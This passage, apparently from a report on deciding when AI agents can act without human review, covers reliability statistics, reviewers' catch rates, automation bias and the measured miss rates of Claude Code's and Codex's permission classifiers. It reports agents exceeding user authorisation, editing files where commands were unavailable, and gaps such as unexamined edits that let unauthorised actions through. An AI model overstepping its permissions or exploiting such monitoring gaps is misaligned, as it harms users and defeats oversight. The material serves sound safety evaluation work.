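| 13.6% | 33 | 207 | 0.3% | 1.7% |
| 50% | 120 | 120 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 90% | 216 | 24 | 1.8% | 0.2% |

The agent is equally bad in every row. It looks safe with careless clerks because they seldom reject anything, and with careful clerks because few errors reach customers. In the second case, the number of errors reaching customers will rise tenfold when the clerks stop reviewing its decisions. The table also assumes that every loss is discovered, which is unlikely.

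A retailer can correct for missed errors if it knows its clerks' catch rate. If the agent's error rate is e and clerks catch a share c of the errors, they reject a fraction c × e of the proposals. Ruling out a given error rate then takes a run of approvals about 1/c times as long as it would if clerks caught every error. At a catch rate of 13.6%, ruling out an error rate of 1% takes about 2,200 approvals in a row instead of 299. The retailer has to measure the catch rate separately, because approvals and rejections don't reveal it.

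A log of final decisions leaves out errors that reviewers correct before approving a claim. If a clerk changes a proposed refund from $90 to $60 and then approves it, the claim is counted as a success for the agent.

Developers of driverless cars have the same difficulty. During road tests, a safety driver sits behind the wheel and takes over if something goes wrong, and California publishes companies' reports of these takeovers. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, argue against treating the fall in takeovers per mile as a measure of growing safety. Drivers sometimes take over when there is no danger, because they don't trust the car in an unfamiliar situation. They also miss dangers that happen to cause no harm. As the car improves, its driver is likely to trust it more and pay less attention, so takeovers may fall partly because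 the driver has become worse at noticing problems. Clerks who approve hundreds of good proposals in a row could also become worse at noticing bad ones.

If an agent can tell whether anyone is checking its work, its record under observation may not reflect what it does unobserved. This concern is more pressing because several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

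### Measuring the agent alone

The simplest remedy is to log each decision the agent proposes before a clerk can change it. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) describes such a log for a monitor that either allows a driverless car's planned manoeuvre or intervenes. Each entry holds the inputs, the output, the software version and the driving conditions. An assessor later adds the correct answer, using a rule that was fixed in advance and does not use the monitor's score.

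Later events usually show whether the monitor was right to allow a manoeuvre, but they may not show whether it was right to intervene, because a car that brakes and has no accident might have been safe without braking. The assessor then has to reconstruct what would have happened without the intervention. Salako and Muhammad cite work on public-road data that does this by simulating events, including how other drivers might have reacted, but they warn that such reconstructions depend on the model used and may not be definitive.

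The log should also record each kind of error separately. Salako and Muhammad show that totals that combine false alarms with missed dangers can support overconfident safety claims, even when the assessor tries to use them cautiously. For the retailer, the two kinds of error would be paying a false claim and refusing an honest one.

Logging the agent's proposals shows when clerks have silently corrected them, but the clerks' rulings are no more reliable as a standard of correctness here than they were in the calibration set. The retailer therefore needs someone else to judge a random sample of the claims, including approved ones, without seeing the agent's proposal or the first clerk's ruling.

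Another remedy is to run the agent in shadow mode, where it decides every claim but nobody acts on its decisions. Clerks decide the same claims without seeing the agent's decisions, and a senior clerk settles the disagreements. The agent then can't influence the clerks, and the comparison tests its own decisions, before any clerk has corrected them. This still misses errors that the agent and the clerk both make, such as accepting the same forged photograph, so the senior clerk should also check some of the claims on which they agree.

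Shadow running works well for decisions that stand alone, like most refunds, but less well for long jobs. In the fifty-step product recall, once the clerk departs from the agent's proposal, the rest of the job follows the clerk's path, and the retailer can't observe where the agent's choices would have led. The retailer also can't learn from shadow running how customers would respond to the agent, for example whether fraudsters would find out which claims it pays.

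To observe those effects, the retailer has to let the agent act without prior review. It could do this for 299 randomly chosen high-scoring claims and have clerks check them afterwards. Even if the agent got 5% of them wrong, the errors would cost only about $6,000. This comes closest to measuring what the retailer wants to know, though a trial of 299 claims may be too small to attract any fraudsters. For actions that could cost millions, even a short unreviewed trial may be too dangerous.

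### Very low failure rates

A limit of 1% takes hundreds of claims to support. Safety engineers have applied the same reasoning to failure rates too low for any practical amount of testing to confirm. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli considered a system, such as an aircraft's flight controls, whose probability of failure during a ten-hour mission must be at most one in a billion. A system that just meets this limit would run for about 10 billion hours on average before failing. Testers would expect to wait 1.1 million years for the first failure if they ran one copy, or 114 years if they ran 10,000.

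Butler and Finelli, both at NASA, also considered whether developers could save time by fixing bugs and extrapolating the improvement. In one program, the chance of failure on each input was 0.98 after programmers had removed one bug and 0.0008 after they had removed six. If that trend continued, the program would reach the required reliability once they had removed 23 bugs, but testers would wait about 340,000 years for the 23rd bug to appear.

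Software reliability researchers Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached the same conclusion about testing in 1993. In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood writes that the reliability levels anyone can scientifically justify claiming are "relatively modest". According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international safety standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing but recognises that such testing can hardly demonstrate extreme reliability.

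Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation applied the argument to driverless cars in 2016. In 2013, 1.09 people died on American roads for every 100 million miles driven. By the rule of three, a driverless fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show that it is at least as safe. Waymo, the company with the longest record, had driven a little over 20 million miles when Zhao and colleagues wrote in 2020.

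Butler and Finelli calculate that testing is feasible when a system receives inputs rarely but testers can run them quickly, an exception that matters for office work. If each test takes a tenth of a second, a system that handles ten inputs a second needs 1.1 million years of testing, one that handles an input a day needs 1.3 years, and one that handles an input a month needs 16 days.

A refund agent can rerun months of old claims in hours, but someone still has to establish the right answer for each one. When a mistaken deletion would cost $400,000, the agent's error rate must be below one in 100,000, and showing that takes about 300,000 cases without an error. At $4 each, checking them would cost $1.2 million, as much as reviewing the retailer's 100 deletions a month for 250 years.

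### Adding prior evidence

Operators usually know something about a system from its design and earlier tests before it builds up a record. Bayesian inference combines this knowledge with the record, but it normally requires a full prior distribution, which assigns a probability to every possible failure rate. Few people can justify a particular prior, and when the record contains no failures, the result depends heavily on which one is chosen.

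Conservative Bayesian inference requires much less. The assessor states only what the evidence supports, such as 90% confidence that the failure rate is no higher than some goal. The method then considers every prior distribution that fits this statement and uses the one that gives the least favourable answer. Let g be the goal, θ the prior confidence in meeting it, and p the failure rate that the assessor wants to rule out. After n actions without a failure, the lowest justifiable confidence that the rate is at most p is

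θ(1 − g)ⁿ / [θ(1 − g)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

The least favourable prior puts probability θ on a failure rate of exactly g, and the rest just above p, where an unacceptable system is hardest to detect. If the retailer's goal is 0.1% and it wants 95% confidence in a rate of at most 1%, the formula gives these run lengths:

| Prior confidence in a rate of 0.1% or less | Clean claims needed |
|---|---|
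| 10% | 569 |
| 50% | 326 |
| 90% | 83 |

Without prior evidence, the bound requires 299 failure-free cases. Zhao and colleagues found the same pattern for driverless cars. An assessor who was already 90% confident that a car was a hundred times safer than a human driver would need 69 million failure-free miles instead of 275 million, but one who was only 10% confident would need 476 million.

The shorter run is justified only if there is good evidence for the 90% confidence. For cars, Zhao and colleagues suggest that this confidence could come from a simple backup system that brings the car to a safe stop, because engineers can verify such a system by conventional methods. The refund agent has no equivalent for judging photographs. Its error rate on high-scoring claims in the calibration set was 0.5%, so the retailer could hardly be 90% confident that the agent meets the 0.1% goal, and it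 can't rely on the run of 83.

The goal also limits what the retailer can conclude from the record. It can't conclude that the error rate is below 0.1%, however many clean claims follow, because its prior statement doesn't distinguish between rates below that level.

Failures can greatly increase the amount of testing needed, even when an assessor starts with a strong prior. Kalra and Paddock's method needs about 5 billion miles to show that a car is 20% safer than human drivers. Zhao and colleagues would expect about 43 deaths over that distance. If those deaths occurred, the conservative method would require 79 billion miles, even for an assessor who began with 90% confidence in the much stricter goal.

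Operators can also use the method to expand autonomy in stages. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, calculate the lowest justifiable probability that a system will handle its next m cases without a failure. Suppose the retailer could justify 90% confidence that the agent's error rate is 0.1% or less. The lowest justifiable probability that the agent will handle all of the next 100 claims correctly is then 81% before any testing and 90% after 1,000 claims without an error.

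The operator begins with a period of unreviewed work short enough to keep the risk acceptable, and extends it as the record grows. Extending the period gradually limits the damage if the prior was wrong. This matters most where a single failure would be serious, and less for refunds, where the retailer cares about the number of errors and can tolerate a few.

### When a record is too clean

More tests without failures can eventually reduce confidence in a system. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, studied an assessor who slightly doubts that test results are independent. Their example is a nuclear safety system that is allowed to fail on at most one demand in 10,000. The assessor sees a 5% chance that successes and failures come in clusters, and another 5% chance that they tend to alternate.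 As tests without failures accumulate, the lowest justifiable confidence in the system rises to a peak, then falls towards zero.

The refund record shows how this can happen. Suppose the agent has an error rate of 0.5%, and the retailer is 95% sure that its clerk reads every claim and catches every error. The other 5% is the chance that the clerk approves everything without reading it. A careful clerk would approve 299 claims in a row only 22% of the time, while a clerk who isn't reading would always do so. The chance that the clerk isn't reading therefore rises from 5% to 19% after 299 approvals without a rejection, and to 89% after 1,000.

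Salako and Zhao list similar explanations for a long clean run, including tests that are too easy and a checking procedure that misses errors. The longer the clean run, the more plausible these explanations become compared with the possibility that the system fails occasionally and has avoided failure by chance. Their paper *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) identifies cases where a record with some failures justifies more confidence than one with none. In the refund example, a single rejection would show that the clerk is reading at least some of the claims.

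The fall towards zero is a worst case, and only the possibility of clustering causes it. Alternating results make no visible difference. Salako and Zhao's early results also suggest that the fall largely disappears if the assessor has some reason to believe that the software contains no faults. Such a belief may be plausible for a small protection program, but hardly for a language model. A retailer that sees far fewer rejections than its calibration test predicted should therefore investigate the review process before counting the run in the agent's favour.

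### After a change of model, prompt or tools

A track record describes the version that produced it. Zhao and colleagues calculated how much of a car's record an assessor can carry over to a new version. The old version has driven 69 million miles without a death, which is enough for the assessor with 90% prior confidence. If the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse, no more miles are needed. An assessor who is 99% confident of this needs about 19 million more miles, and one who is 80% confident needs about 170 million.

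The last figure is more than the 69 million that the old version needed from scratch, because the assessor had direct evidence about the old version's design but knows only that the new one is probably no worse. The same formula applies to the retailer's example, with 90% prior confidence and 83 clean claims. After a change of model, the retailer would need 24 more clean claims if it were 99% sure that the new model was no worse, and 218 more if it were 80% sure.

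A history of improvement doesn't justify the 99%. Zhao and colleagues point out that a system can improve on average while some updates make it worse, and a forecast from the trend can't detect a bad update until failures appear. A more accurate version can also have less reliable confidence scores, as with the upgraded models discussed earlier.

Zhao and colleagues suggest simulators and libraries of regression tests, which repeat old cases on a new version, as possible evidence that an update is no worse. A log of inputs and proposals gives the retailer such a library. If it changes the model or the prompt, it can run both versions on the 6,000 high-scoring claims and compare their decisions. If they agree on 5,980, clerks need to check only the other 20, and the number of errors can't have risen by more than 20, or 0.33 percentage points. The retailer also has to recompute the confidence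 scores, because different claims may pass the threshold under the new version.

A change of tools is harder to test this way. Old files show what the agent decided with the old payment tool, but not whether it will notice when a new one rejects a refund or pays it twice. For that, the retailer needs new cases in which the agent uses the new tool and a clerk checks what happened.

Changes to the gate can also affect the record. Taneja and Weber report that some updates to OATS moved certain commands from one action type to another. An operator who kept the old counts would then be using approvals of one set of commands to promote a different set.

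## Comparisons with the human reviewers being replaced

If clerks stop reviewing the high-scoring claims, the retailer lets through only the additional errors that the clerks would have caught, so it has to measure what share of errors they catch. The most direct way is to give the clerks claims with known errors without telling them.

### A planted dangerous command

The largest test of this kind compared two modes of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. In manual mode, the agent asks the user to approve commands one at a time. In auto mode, a permission classifier decides instead, and blocks actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. Anthropic made auto mode the default for most of its plans in August, and *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports how the two kinds of review compared.

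A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. They worked in a test environment, not on their own projects. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Nothing dangerous ran. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour the study measured.

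They stopped 143 of the dangerous commands, or 13.6%. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The published counts give the full breakdown, some of it by subtraction:

| | Person stopped it | Person approved it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked it | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Classifier allowed it | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

Adding the person back as a second check would have raised the catch rate only from 89.0% to 89.6%. The testers stopped 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier allowed. If their catches had been independent of the classifier's, they would have stopped about 16. They probably stopped fewer because some commands looked harmless to both.

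The share of dangerous commands that people stopped also fell, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Part of this drop may be a selection effect, since testers who approve without reading get through more prompts.

Some features of the study probably lowered the human catch rate. Testers lose nothing by approving a deletion in a test environment, whereas developers might well notice a command that touches their own database. Other features probably raised the rate. The testers knew they were being evaluated, and the planted commands were clearly dangerous, while many real mistakes are harder to spot.

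Anthropic was also testing its own product, and it has a commercial interest in interrupting users less often. A few debatable choices can't explain a gap as wide as the one between 13.6% and 89%, but the 89% depends on which commands the study used. A reviewer who refused every command would have scored 100%, and the article gives no false-alarm rate from the experiment for either side.

The 13.6% figure does not apply directly to refund clerks. At a wage of $24 an hour, a $4 review pays for ten minutes of reading, far longer than most people spend on a permission prompt. The retailer's clerks may catch many more errors than the testers did, or they may have got into the habit of approving claims at a glance.

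### What approval rates reveal

Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts. *Introducing “Approve for me” in Kiro* (Giri and Raina, 2026) reports that users of Amazon's coding tool Kiro approved 97.1% of permission requests in one week, during which Kiro asked permission before 15.8% of its tool calls.

OpenAI's similar published figure of 99.1% is the approval rate of a machine, Auto-review, which is a permission classifier for the coding agent Codex. Codex can act freely inside a sandbox, a restricted area of the computer, but has to ask before acting outside it. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) compares the classifier's decisions with requests that users had approved. The 99.1% is therefore evidence that Auto-review rarely blocks what users would allow, but not that users were right to allow it. In an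 illustrative sample of 10,000 actions, 720 went to the classifier, which denied 7, and Codex stopped to ask the user 3 times.

A high approval rate doesn't prove that reviewers are careless. Suppose the retailer's 12,000 high-scoring claims include 60 errors. A clerk who caught all the errors would approve 99.5% of the claims, and one who caught 13.6% of them would approve 99.93%, so the retailer could hardly tell the two apart by approval rate.

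The contrast between prompts and plans is more informative. When Claude Code presents a plan for a whole task, users reject it 39% of the time. Many of those users probably wanted something different, so 39% isn't the rate at which they catch errors, but it suggests that people read the plans. Prompts for single commands are harder to interpret. According to *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving rather than growing trust. This is another reason to doubt rules that give an agent more autonomy after a run of approvals.

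Many users avoid the prompts. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks, and 13.4% of Kiro sessions in the sample week started with every tool trusted. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of file incidents involving agents and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, automatic approval let the actions through. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the user's files. For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains.

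For these users, the realistic alternative to an automated check is no check. A retailer should find out whether its clerks have the same habit and are approving claims a page at a time.

### Harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic also looked for harm in real use by examining sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. The sessions came from accounts that had agreed to such use of their data. A model graded each session from 0 to 10 for the severity of any harm, and separately for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity of 7 meant damage on the scale of deleting rows from a business's live database.

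Among the flagged sessions, 6.3% of manual sessions and 2.4% of auto-mode sessions contained harm that was at least that severe and that the user had not explicitly requested. Auto mode had a lower rate at every severity level Anthropic tested.

These users were working on their own projects, which answers one objection to the experiment. But they also chose their own mode, and some may keep manual approval because they work on production systems, where mistakes do more damage.

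The percentages also depend on which sessions the safety systems flag. If they flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto-mode sessions, 10,000 sessions of each kind would include 100 flagged manual sessions, about 6 with serious harm, and 300 flagged auto-mode sessions, about 7 with serious harm. Auto mode would be slightly worse per session, despite its lower percentage. The article doesn't give the flagging rates, so the comparison supports the experiment but would be weak evidence alone.

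### Why people miss rare errors

A similar problem occurs when people search images for rare targets. They miss a larger share of targets when targets are rarer, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that cutting the share of bags that contained a target from 50% to 1% raised the miss rate fourfold in one artificial baggage-screening task. The effect also occurs in trained radiologists and airport security officers. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that untrained observers can miss 40% or more of targets when targets appear in 10% of images or fewer.

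People may miss rare targets for several reasons. Those who nearly always answer "nothing there" get into the habit of answering quickly. They may also start to demand stronger evidence before they report a target. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) examine this change in a meta-analysis, *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*. Attention also drifts. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) tracked mind wandering in 60 people who searched for either rare or common targets, and concluded that it was the main reason people missed the rare ones (*Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*).

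The effect is hard to remove. In one set of experiments, researchers tried seven remedies, including slower responses and a second searcher. Only inserting bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, and it also increased false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planting test images among the real ones did not improve detection over having two people read each scan.

Checking a refund claim takes more thought than checking a picture of a suitcase, so the retailer can't assume its clerks have these same miss rates. But the effect probably runs in the same direction, with clerks missing a larger share of errors when errors are rarer. Among the 10,000 settled claims in the calibration set, the agent got 0.5% of claims wrong above the threshold and about 12% wrong below it, so human review is likely to be weakest on the claims that the gate would exempt. If the agent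 improves, errors above the threshold will become even rarer, and the clerks may catch an even smaller share of them.

### The influence of the agent's proposal

Human reviewers usually see what the agent proposes before deciding, so they may be prone to automation bias, the tendency to trust an automated system's output too much and check it too little. This bias can be severe. In *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026), only 8.6% of 303 participants noticed that a compromised agent was misleading them.

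Experts can also be influenced when no one is trying to deceive them. *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, published by Anthropic in October 2026) reports a trial in which 50 professional analysts were asked to evaluate a farm advice programme with Claude Code's help and recommend whether to expand or end it. The analysts had to make four choices of method, each with two defensible options. For each choice, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour. The analysts didn't know this, and the agent argued honestly for its assigned option.

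The analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. When the agent disagreed with a side an analyst had already taken, the analyst switched in 60% of cases, according to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German report on the trial. Afterwards, 77% of the analysts repeated the agent's arguments when justifying their choices, but only 15% mentioned the agent.

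The agent's direct effect on the final recommendation was smaller and not statistically significant. However, the agent's assigned positions on the four choices alone predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation. So an analyst could make the final decision personally after the agent had largely determined it.

The trial used a single task with invented data, and the analysts knew the methods but not the subject. The researchers had also told the agent to take a side. Both options were always defensible, so following the agent was never an error, and the 86% doesn't measure how many errors reviewers catch. It does mean that a reviewer's agreement is not an independent second opinion. When the evidence about a missing parcel could support either decision, a clerk who has just read the agent's argument for refusing will probably refuse.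 The retailer can reduce this influence by having clerks record their own decision before they see the agent's.

### A test with frequent errors

People did much better in an experiment where bad actions were common. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day of errands. The agent proposed 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading bank transactions or buying an airport lounge pass.

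Participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of those seven bad actions, more than four times the rate in Anthropic's study. The prevalence effect may explain part of the difference, because 39% of the actions were bad. It may also have helped that the prompts described each action in plain language and that the session took only about 11 minutes. Some of the "misses" were arguably matters of taste. For example, 30 of the 34 people in this group let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight.

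For a second group, a model screened the actions first. It let 8 through and sent 10 to the participant, including all 7 bad ones. But the participants then blocked only 53.9% of the bad actions. The retailer's gate has the same weakness, because a low score only sends a wrong decision to a clerk, who still has to recognise the error.

A third group set standing rules to allow, forbid or ask about each kind of action. They received an average of 10.9 prompts instead of 18, yet they approved two thirds of the bad actions that reached them and blocked about 40% of all the bad actions. The groups were small, and Yan did not assign everyone in the third group at random. Still, the result suggests that fewer prompts don't necessarily make people more careful.

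### Better review of fewer decisions

A low catch rate is as much a reason to change human review as to end it. The retailer's agent makes about 1,000 errors in 20,000 claims, 60 of them above the threshold and 940 below. If clerks review every claim and catch half of the errors, 500 get through. If they review only the 8,000 claims below the threshold, all 60 errors above it get through, but fewer than 500 get through in total if the clerks catch more than 53% of the other 940. They could spend two and a half times as long on each claim for the same money.

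Extra time will help only if the clerks have something useful to read. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) reports that most commercial coding agents show a raw command on a single line as the approval prompt, and describes approval of a whole plan as one alternative. Reviewing actions separately can also miss harm that arises only from their combination. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) proposes that an approval request should restate what the user wanted, state the combined consequence of the steps, and apply only to the exact action under review. For the retailer, this would mean telling a clerk that the last five refunds, each reasonable alone, all went to the same bank account.

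Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. Its own study found that people catch 13.6% of dangerous commands, but a developer who reads one change to the live database a week is in a very different position from a tester on the fiftieth prompt of a session. The 39% rejection rate for plans suggests that people read some requests carefully, although no one has measured how many dangerous changes they catch that way.

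### From the classifier to the confidence gate

An automated check can do better than a tired reviewer and still be unsafe. The software developer Simon Willison (2026), in a blog post also titled *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepts that constant approval requests wear people out and that auto mode is the better system, but objects that it still lets through 11% of dangerous actions. He wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's results and prefers to run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm.

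Total harm depends on the amount of work as well as the miss rate. Of 1,000 dangerous commands, about 864 would get past people like the testers and 110 past the classifier. Auto mode is meant to let the agent work for longer without supervision. If the agent attempted eight times as many dangerous commands as a result, the total harm would be about the same as before. The retailer should therefore keep its absolute limit of 1% rather than only require the agent to make fewer mistakes than the clerks.

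The classifier's success also doesn't show that a threshold on the agent's own confidence would work, because the two controls catch different kinds of mistakes. Trębacz and colleagues keep their classifier separate from the agent because an agent built to finish its task is under pressure to treat approval as an obstacle, but a confidence score often comes from the same model that made the decision.

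The gate's closest equivalent to a catch rate is the share of wrong decisions that score below the threshold, which was 470 of 500 (94%) in the retailer's calibration set. This figure is not comparable to the classifier's 89%, because the classifier blocks a command outright, while the gate only passes the claim to a clerk.

The retailer can estimate its clerks' catch rate by planting wrong proposals among the high-scoring claims. These should be copies of mistakes the agent has made with high confidence, because obvious errors would inflate the catch rate. If the clerks caught 41 of 300 planted errors, their catch rate would be about 14%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 10% to 18%.

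Planting all 300 in one month would raise the share of errors in that stream from 0.5% to 2.9%, and the clerks might become more alert than usual. Planting 20 a month would keep conditions close to normal, but the test would take 15 months. The retailer should run any automated check that might replace the clerks on the same planted claims, so that it can count the errors each catches that the other misses. The payment system also has to hold every planted refund, even after a clerk approves it.

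## Tests on rare and ambiguous cases

The retailer has to plant errors because ordinary traffic contains too few of them, and the shortage is worse for actions that rarely go wrong but do serious harm when they do. If one action in 10,000 is harmful, a random sample of 10,000 contains one on average and has a 37% chance of containing none. A check that blocked nothing would therefore pass the test more than a third of the time. Collecting 300 harmful actions, the number of claims planted in the clerks' test, would take a random sample of about three million, and having people judge them all at $4 each would cost $12 million.

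Actions that could do lasting damage are uncommon. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) estimates that 0.8% of 998,481 sampled tool calls were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Most of those were presumably what the user wanted, so the harmful share is even smaller.

### How a miss rate combines with prevalence

Suppose an agent takes a million actions, 100 of them harmful, and a permission classifier misses 11% of harmful actions, as Claude Code's did in the experiment with paid testers. Then 11 harmful actions go ahead. In general,

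harmful actions carried out = actions × prevalence × miss rate,

where prevalence is the share of actions that are harmful. A test on constructed cases measures only the miss rate. If 1,000 of the million actions were harmful instead of 100, the same classifier would let through 110.

Low prevalence also means that most actions a classifier blocks are harmless. If it blocks 0.4% of harmless actions, that is about 4,000 false alarms, compared with the 89 harmful actions it correctly blocks. An operator who reads the blocked actions will find about 45 false alarms for every harmful action, and may conclude that the classifier is too strict.

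The same formula gives the 60 errors that the retailer's gate auto-advances each month (20,000 claims × a 5% error rate × the 6% of errors that score above the threshold).

### How developers construct hard cases

Past incidents are the most realistic source of test cases. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026) builds its tasks from documented cases in which agents exceeded their instructions. Each task separately specifies what the user asked for, what counts as finishing, and which actions go beyond the user's permission, so an agent can finish the job and still fail the test. Across 6,864 runs, agents overstepped 14.0% of the time when they consulted the user before finishing and 21.6% of the time when they did not. The agents chose when to ask, so differences between the tasks may account for part of that gap.

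Incidents are scarce, so developers also generate synthetic cases. These are easy to produce in large numbers, but they mostly cover dangers the developers have already thought of.

A third method keeps the action the same and changes the evidence. In *Same Operation, Different Permission*, Jing, Chen and colleagues (2026) wrote 50 scenarios, each with one operation in four contexts. Two contexts permit the operation and two forbid it, so a checker that always approves or always refuses gets half of them wrong. A refund, for example, is forbidden when a manager has withdrawn the agent's authority to issue refunds. Three security experts labelled the 200 contexts independently, and all three agreed on 186.

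Pairing permitted requests with forbidden ones reveals failures that a single error rate would hide. In a test with 80 of each, a model designed to screen for harmful content approved every permitted request, but also 72 of the forbidden ones. A small general model approved none of the forbidden requests when the researchers asked it for a structured assessment. It also approved only 10 of the permitted ones, because the software could not read most of its answers and blocked those requests by default. Unreadable answers accounted for 58 of its 80 correct blocks. When the researchers forced the answers into a valid format, the model approved 71 of the permitted requests and still none of the forbidden ones.

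The retailer could do the same with a missing-parcel claim. In one copy of the file, the courier's photograph shows the customer's door, and in the other it shows a neighbour's. An agent that refuses both refunds with a score of 0.995 is not using the photograph, which should settle the claim.

### Anthropic's figures from March 2026

The first version of Claude Code's permission classifier had two stages. A quick filter flagged any doubtful action, and a slower stage reasoned about each flagged action and made the final decision. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports the classifier's error rates on three test sets.

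| Test set | Error measured | Quick filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real actions from employees' sessions | Harmless actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overreaching actions | Dangerous actions missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data outside | Dangerous actions missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removed about 95% of the false alarms but more than doubled the misses. Both changes matter to users, and a developer who reported only the first row would show the gain in convenience but omit the loss of safety.

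The 17% miss rate is the most relevant figure for safety and also the least certain. It comes from 9 misses in 52 cases, which gives an exact 95% confidence interval of about 8% to 30%. In the example with 100 harmful actions, about 8 to 30 would therefore go ahead. The synthetic result is much more precise, with an interval of roughly 4% to 7%, but it applies only to generated attempts to leak data.

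Anthropic took the 52 actions from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards, so the set excludes dangerous actions that nobody noticed. If those also tend to look harmless to the classifier, its true miss rate is higher than 17%.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented. For example, it treated remarks like "clean up the PR" (a set of proposed code changes) as permission to overwrite the project's shared history, which the user had not asked for. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

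### OpenAI's figures from April 2026

Trębacz and colleagues tested Auto-review, the classifier for Codex, on synthetic cases because OpenAI's traffic contained too few dangerous ones. They reported recall, the share of bad cases that the classifier denied, so the miss rate is 100% minus each figure.

| Test set | Recall | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| Overreaching actions | 90.3% | 9.7% |
| Prompt injection, three categories | 99.3% | 0.7% |
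| Prompt injection, all categories | 90.2% | 9.8% |
| Whole runs from a hard monitoring benchmark | 96.1% | 3.9% |

Prompt injection means hiding instructions for the agent in text that it reads. The two rows for it show that the miss rate depends heavily on the choice of cases, since adding destructive deletions and data tampering raised it from 0.7% to 9.8%. The researchers say that the classifier missed cases mainly because it rated them as not serious enough, and that they often agreed with its rating. Part of the 9.8% may therefore reflect questionable labels.

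OpenAI's classifier missed 9.7% of overreaching actions and Anthropic's missed 17%, but these rates aren't directly comparable. One test used synthetic cases and the other used real ones, and nobody ran both classifiers on the same set. Even if the cases had been equally hard, the difference could be due to chance, because 9.7% lies inside the interval around Anthropic's result.

The 96.1% is a different measure, because a run counts as caught if the classifier would reject any action in it. If a run contains five bad actions and the classifier independently has a 50% chance of catching each one, it has a 97% chance of catching the run.

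The two classifiers also check different actions. Auto-review checks only requests to act outside the sandbox, while Claude Code's classifier checks most commands but not edits to files inside the project folder. Neither company's miss rate includes harmful actions that its classifier does not check.

### Clear intent, unclear scope

In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) built an independent test, AmPermBench, around the confusion over consent that Anthropic had described. Its 128 requests ask an agent to cancel computing jobs, restart services, or delete code branches or old files. Each request makes clear what the user wants but not exactly which objects the agent may change. The requests vary in how precisely they identify the target, how much the agent could affect, and whether the system is in live use. An answer key lists the objects that the agent may change.

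The agent, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, took 253 actions that changed something. Claude Code let through 81.0% of the unauthorised ones, with a 95% confidence interval of 73.8% to 87.4%. The published percentages imply these counts:

| | Unauthorised actions | Authorised actions |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 27 | 22 |
| Classifier allowed | 64 | 47 |
| Classifier never examined | 51 | 42 |
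| Total | 142 | 111 |

The 93 actions in the third row were edits to files inside the project folder. Claude Code allows these automatically because programmers can review them through version control, the system that records changes to code. But in these tasks, editing a file could have the same effect as running a command. Agents often edited files when the command they expected was unavailable. The miss rate reached 92.9% on the file-deletion tasks.

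Fewer than half of the misses were edits that the classifier never examined. Even if it had stopped all 51 of those edits, 45% of the unauthorised actions would still have gone ahead. Among the actions it did examine, it blocked 30% of the unauthorised ones and 32% of the authorised ones, so it failed to distinguish between them. It reacted more to how broad an action looked than to whether the user had permitted it. For example, it scrutinised a command that deleted several branches at once but usually passed one that deleted a single branch belonging to a colleague.

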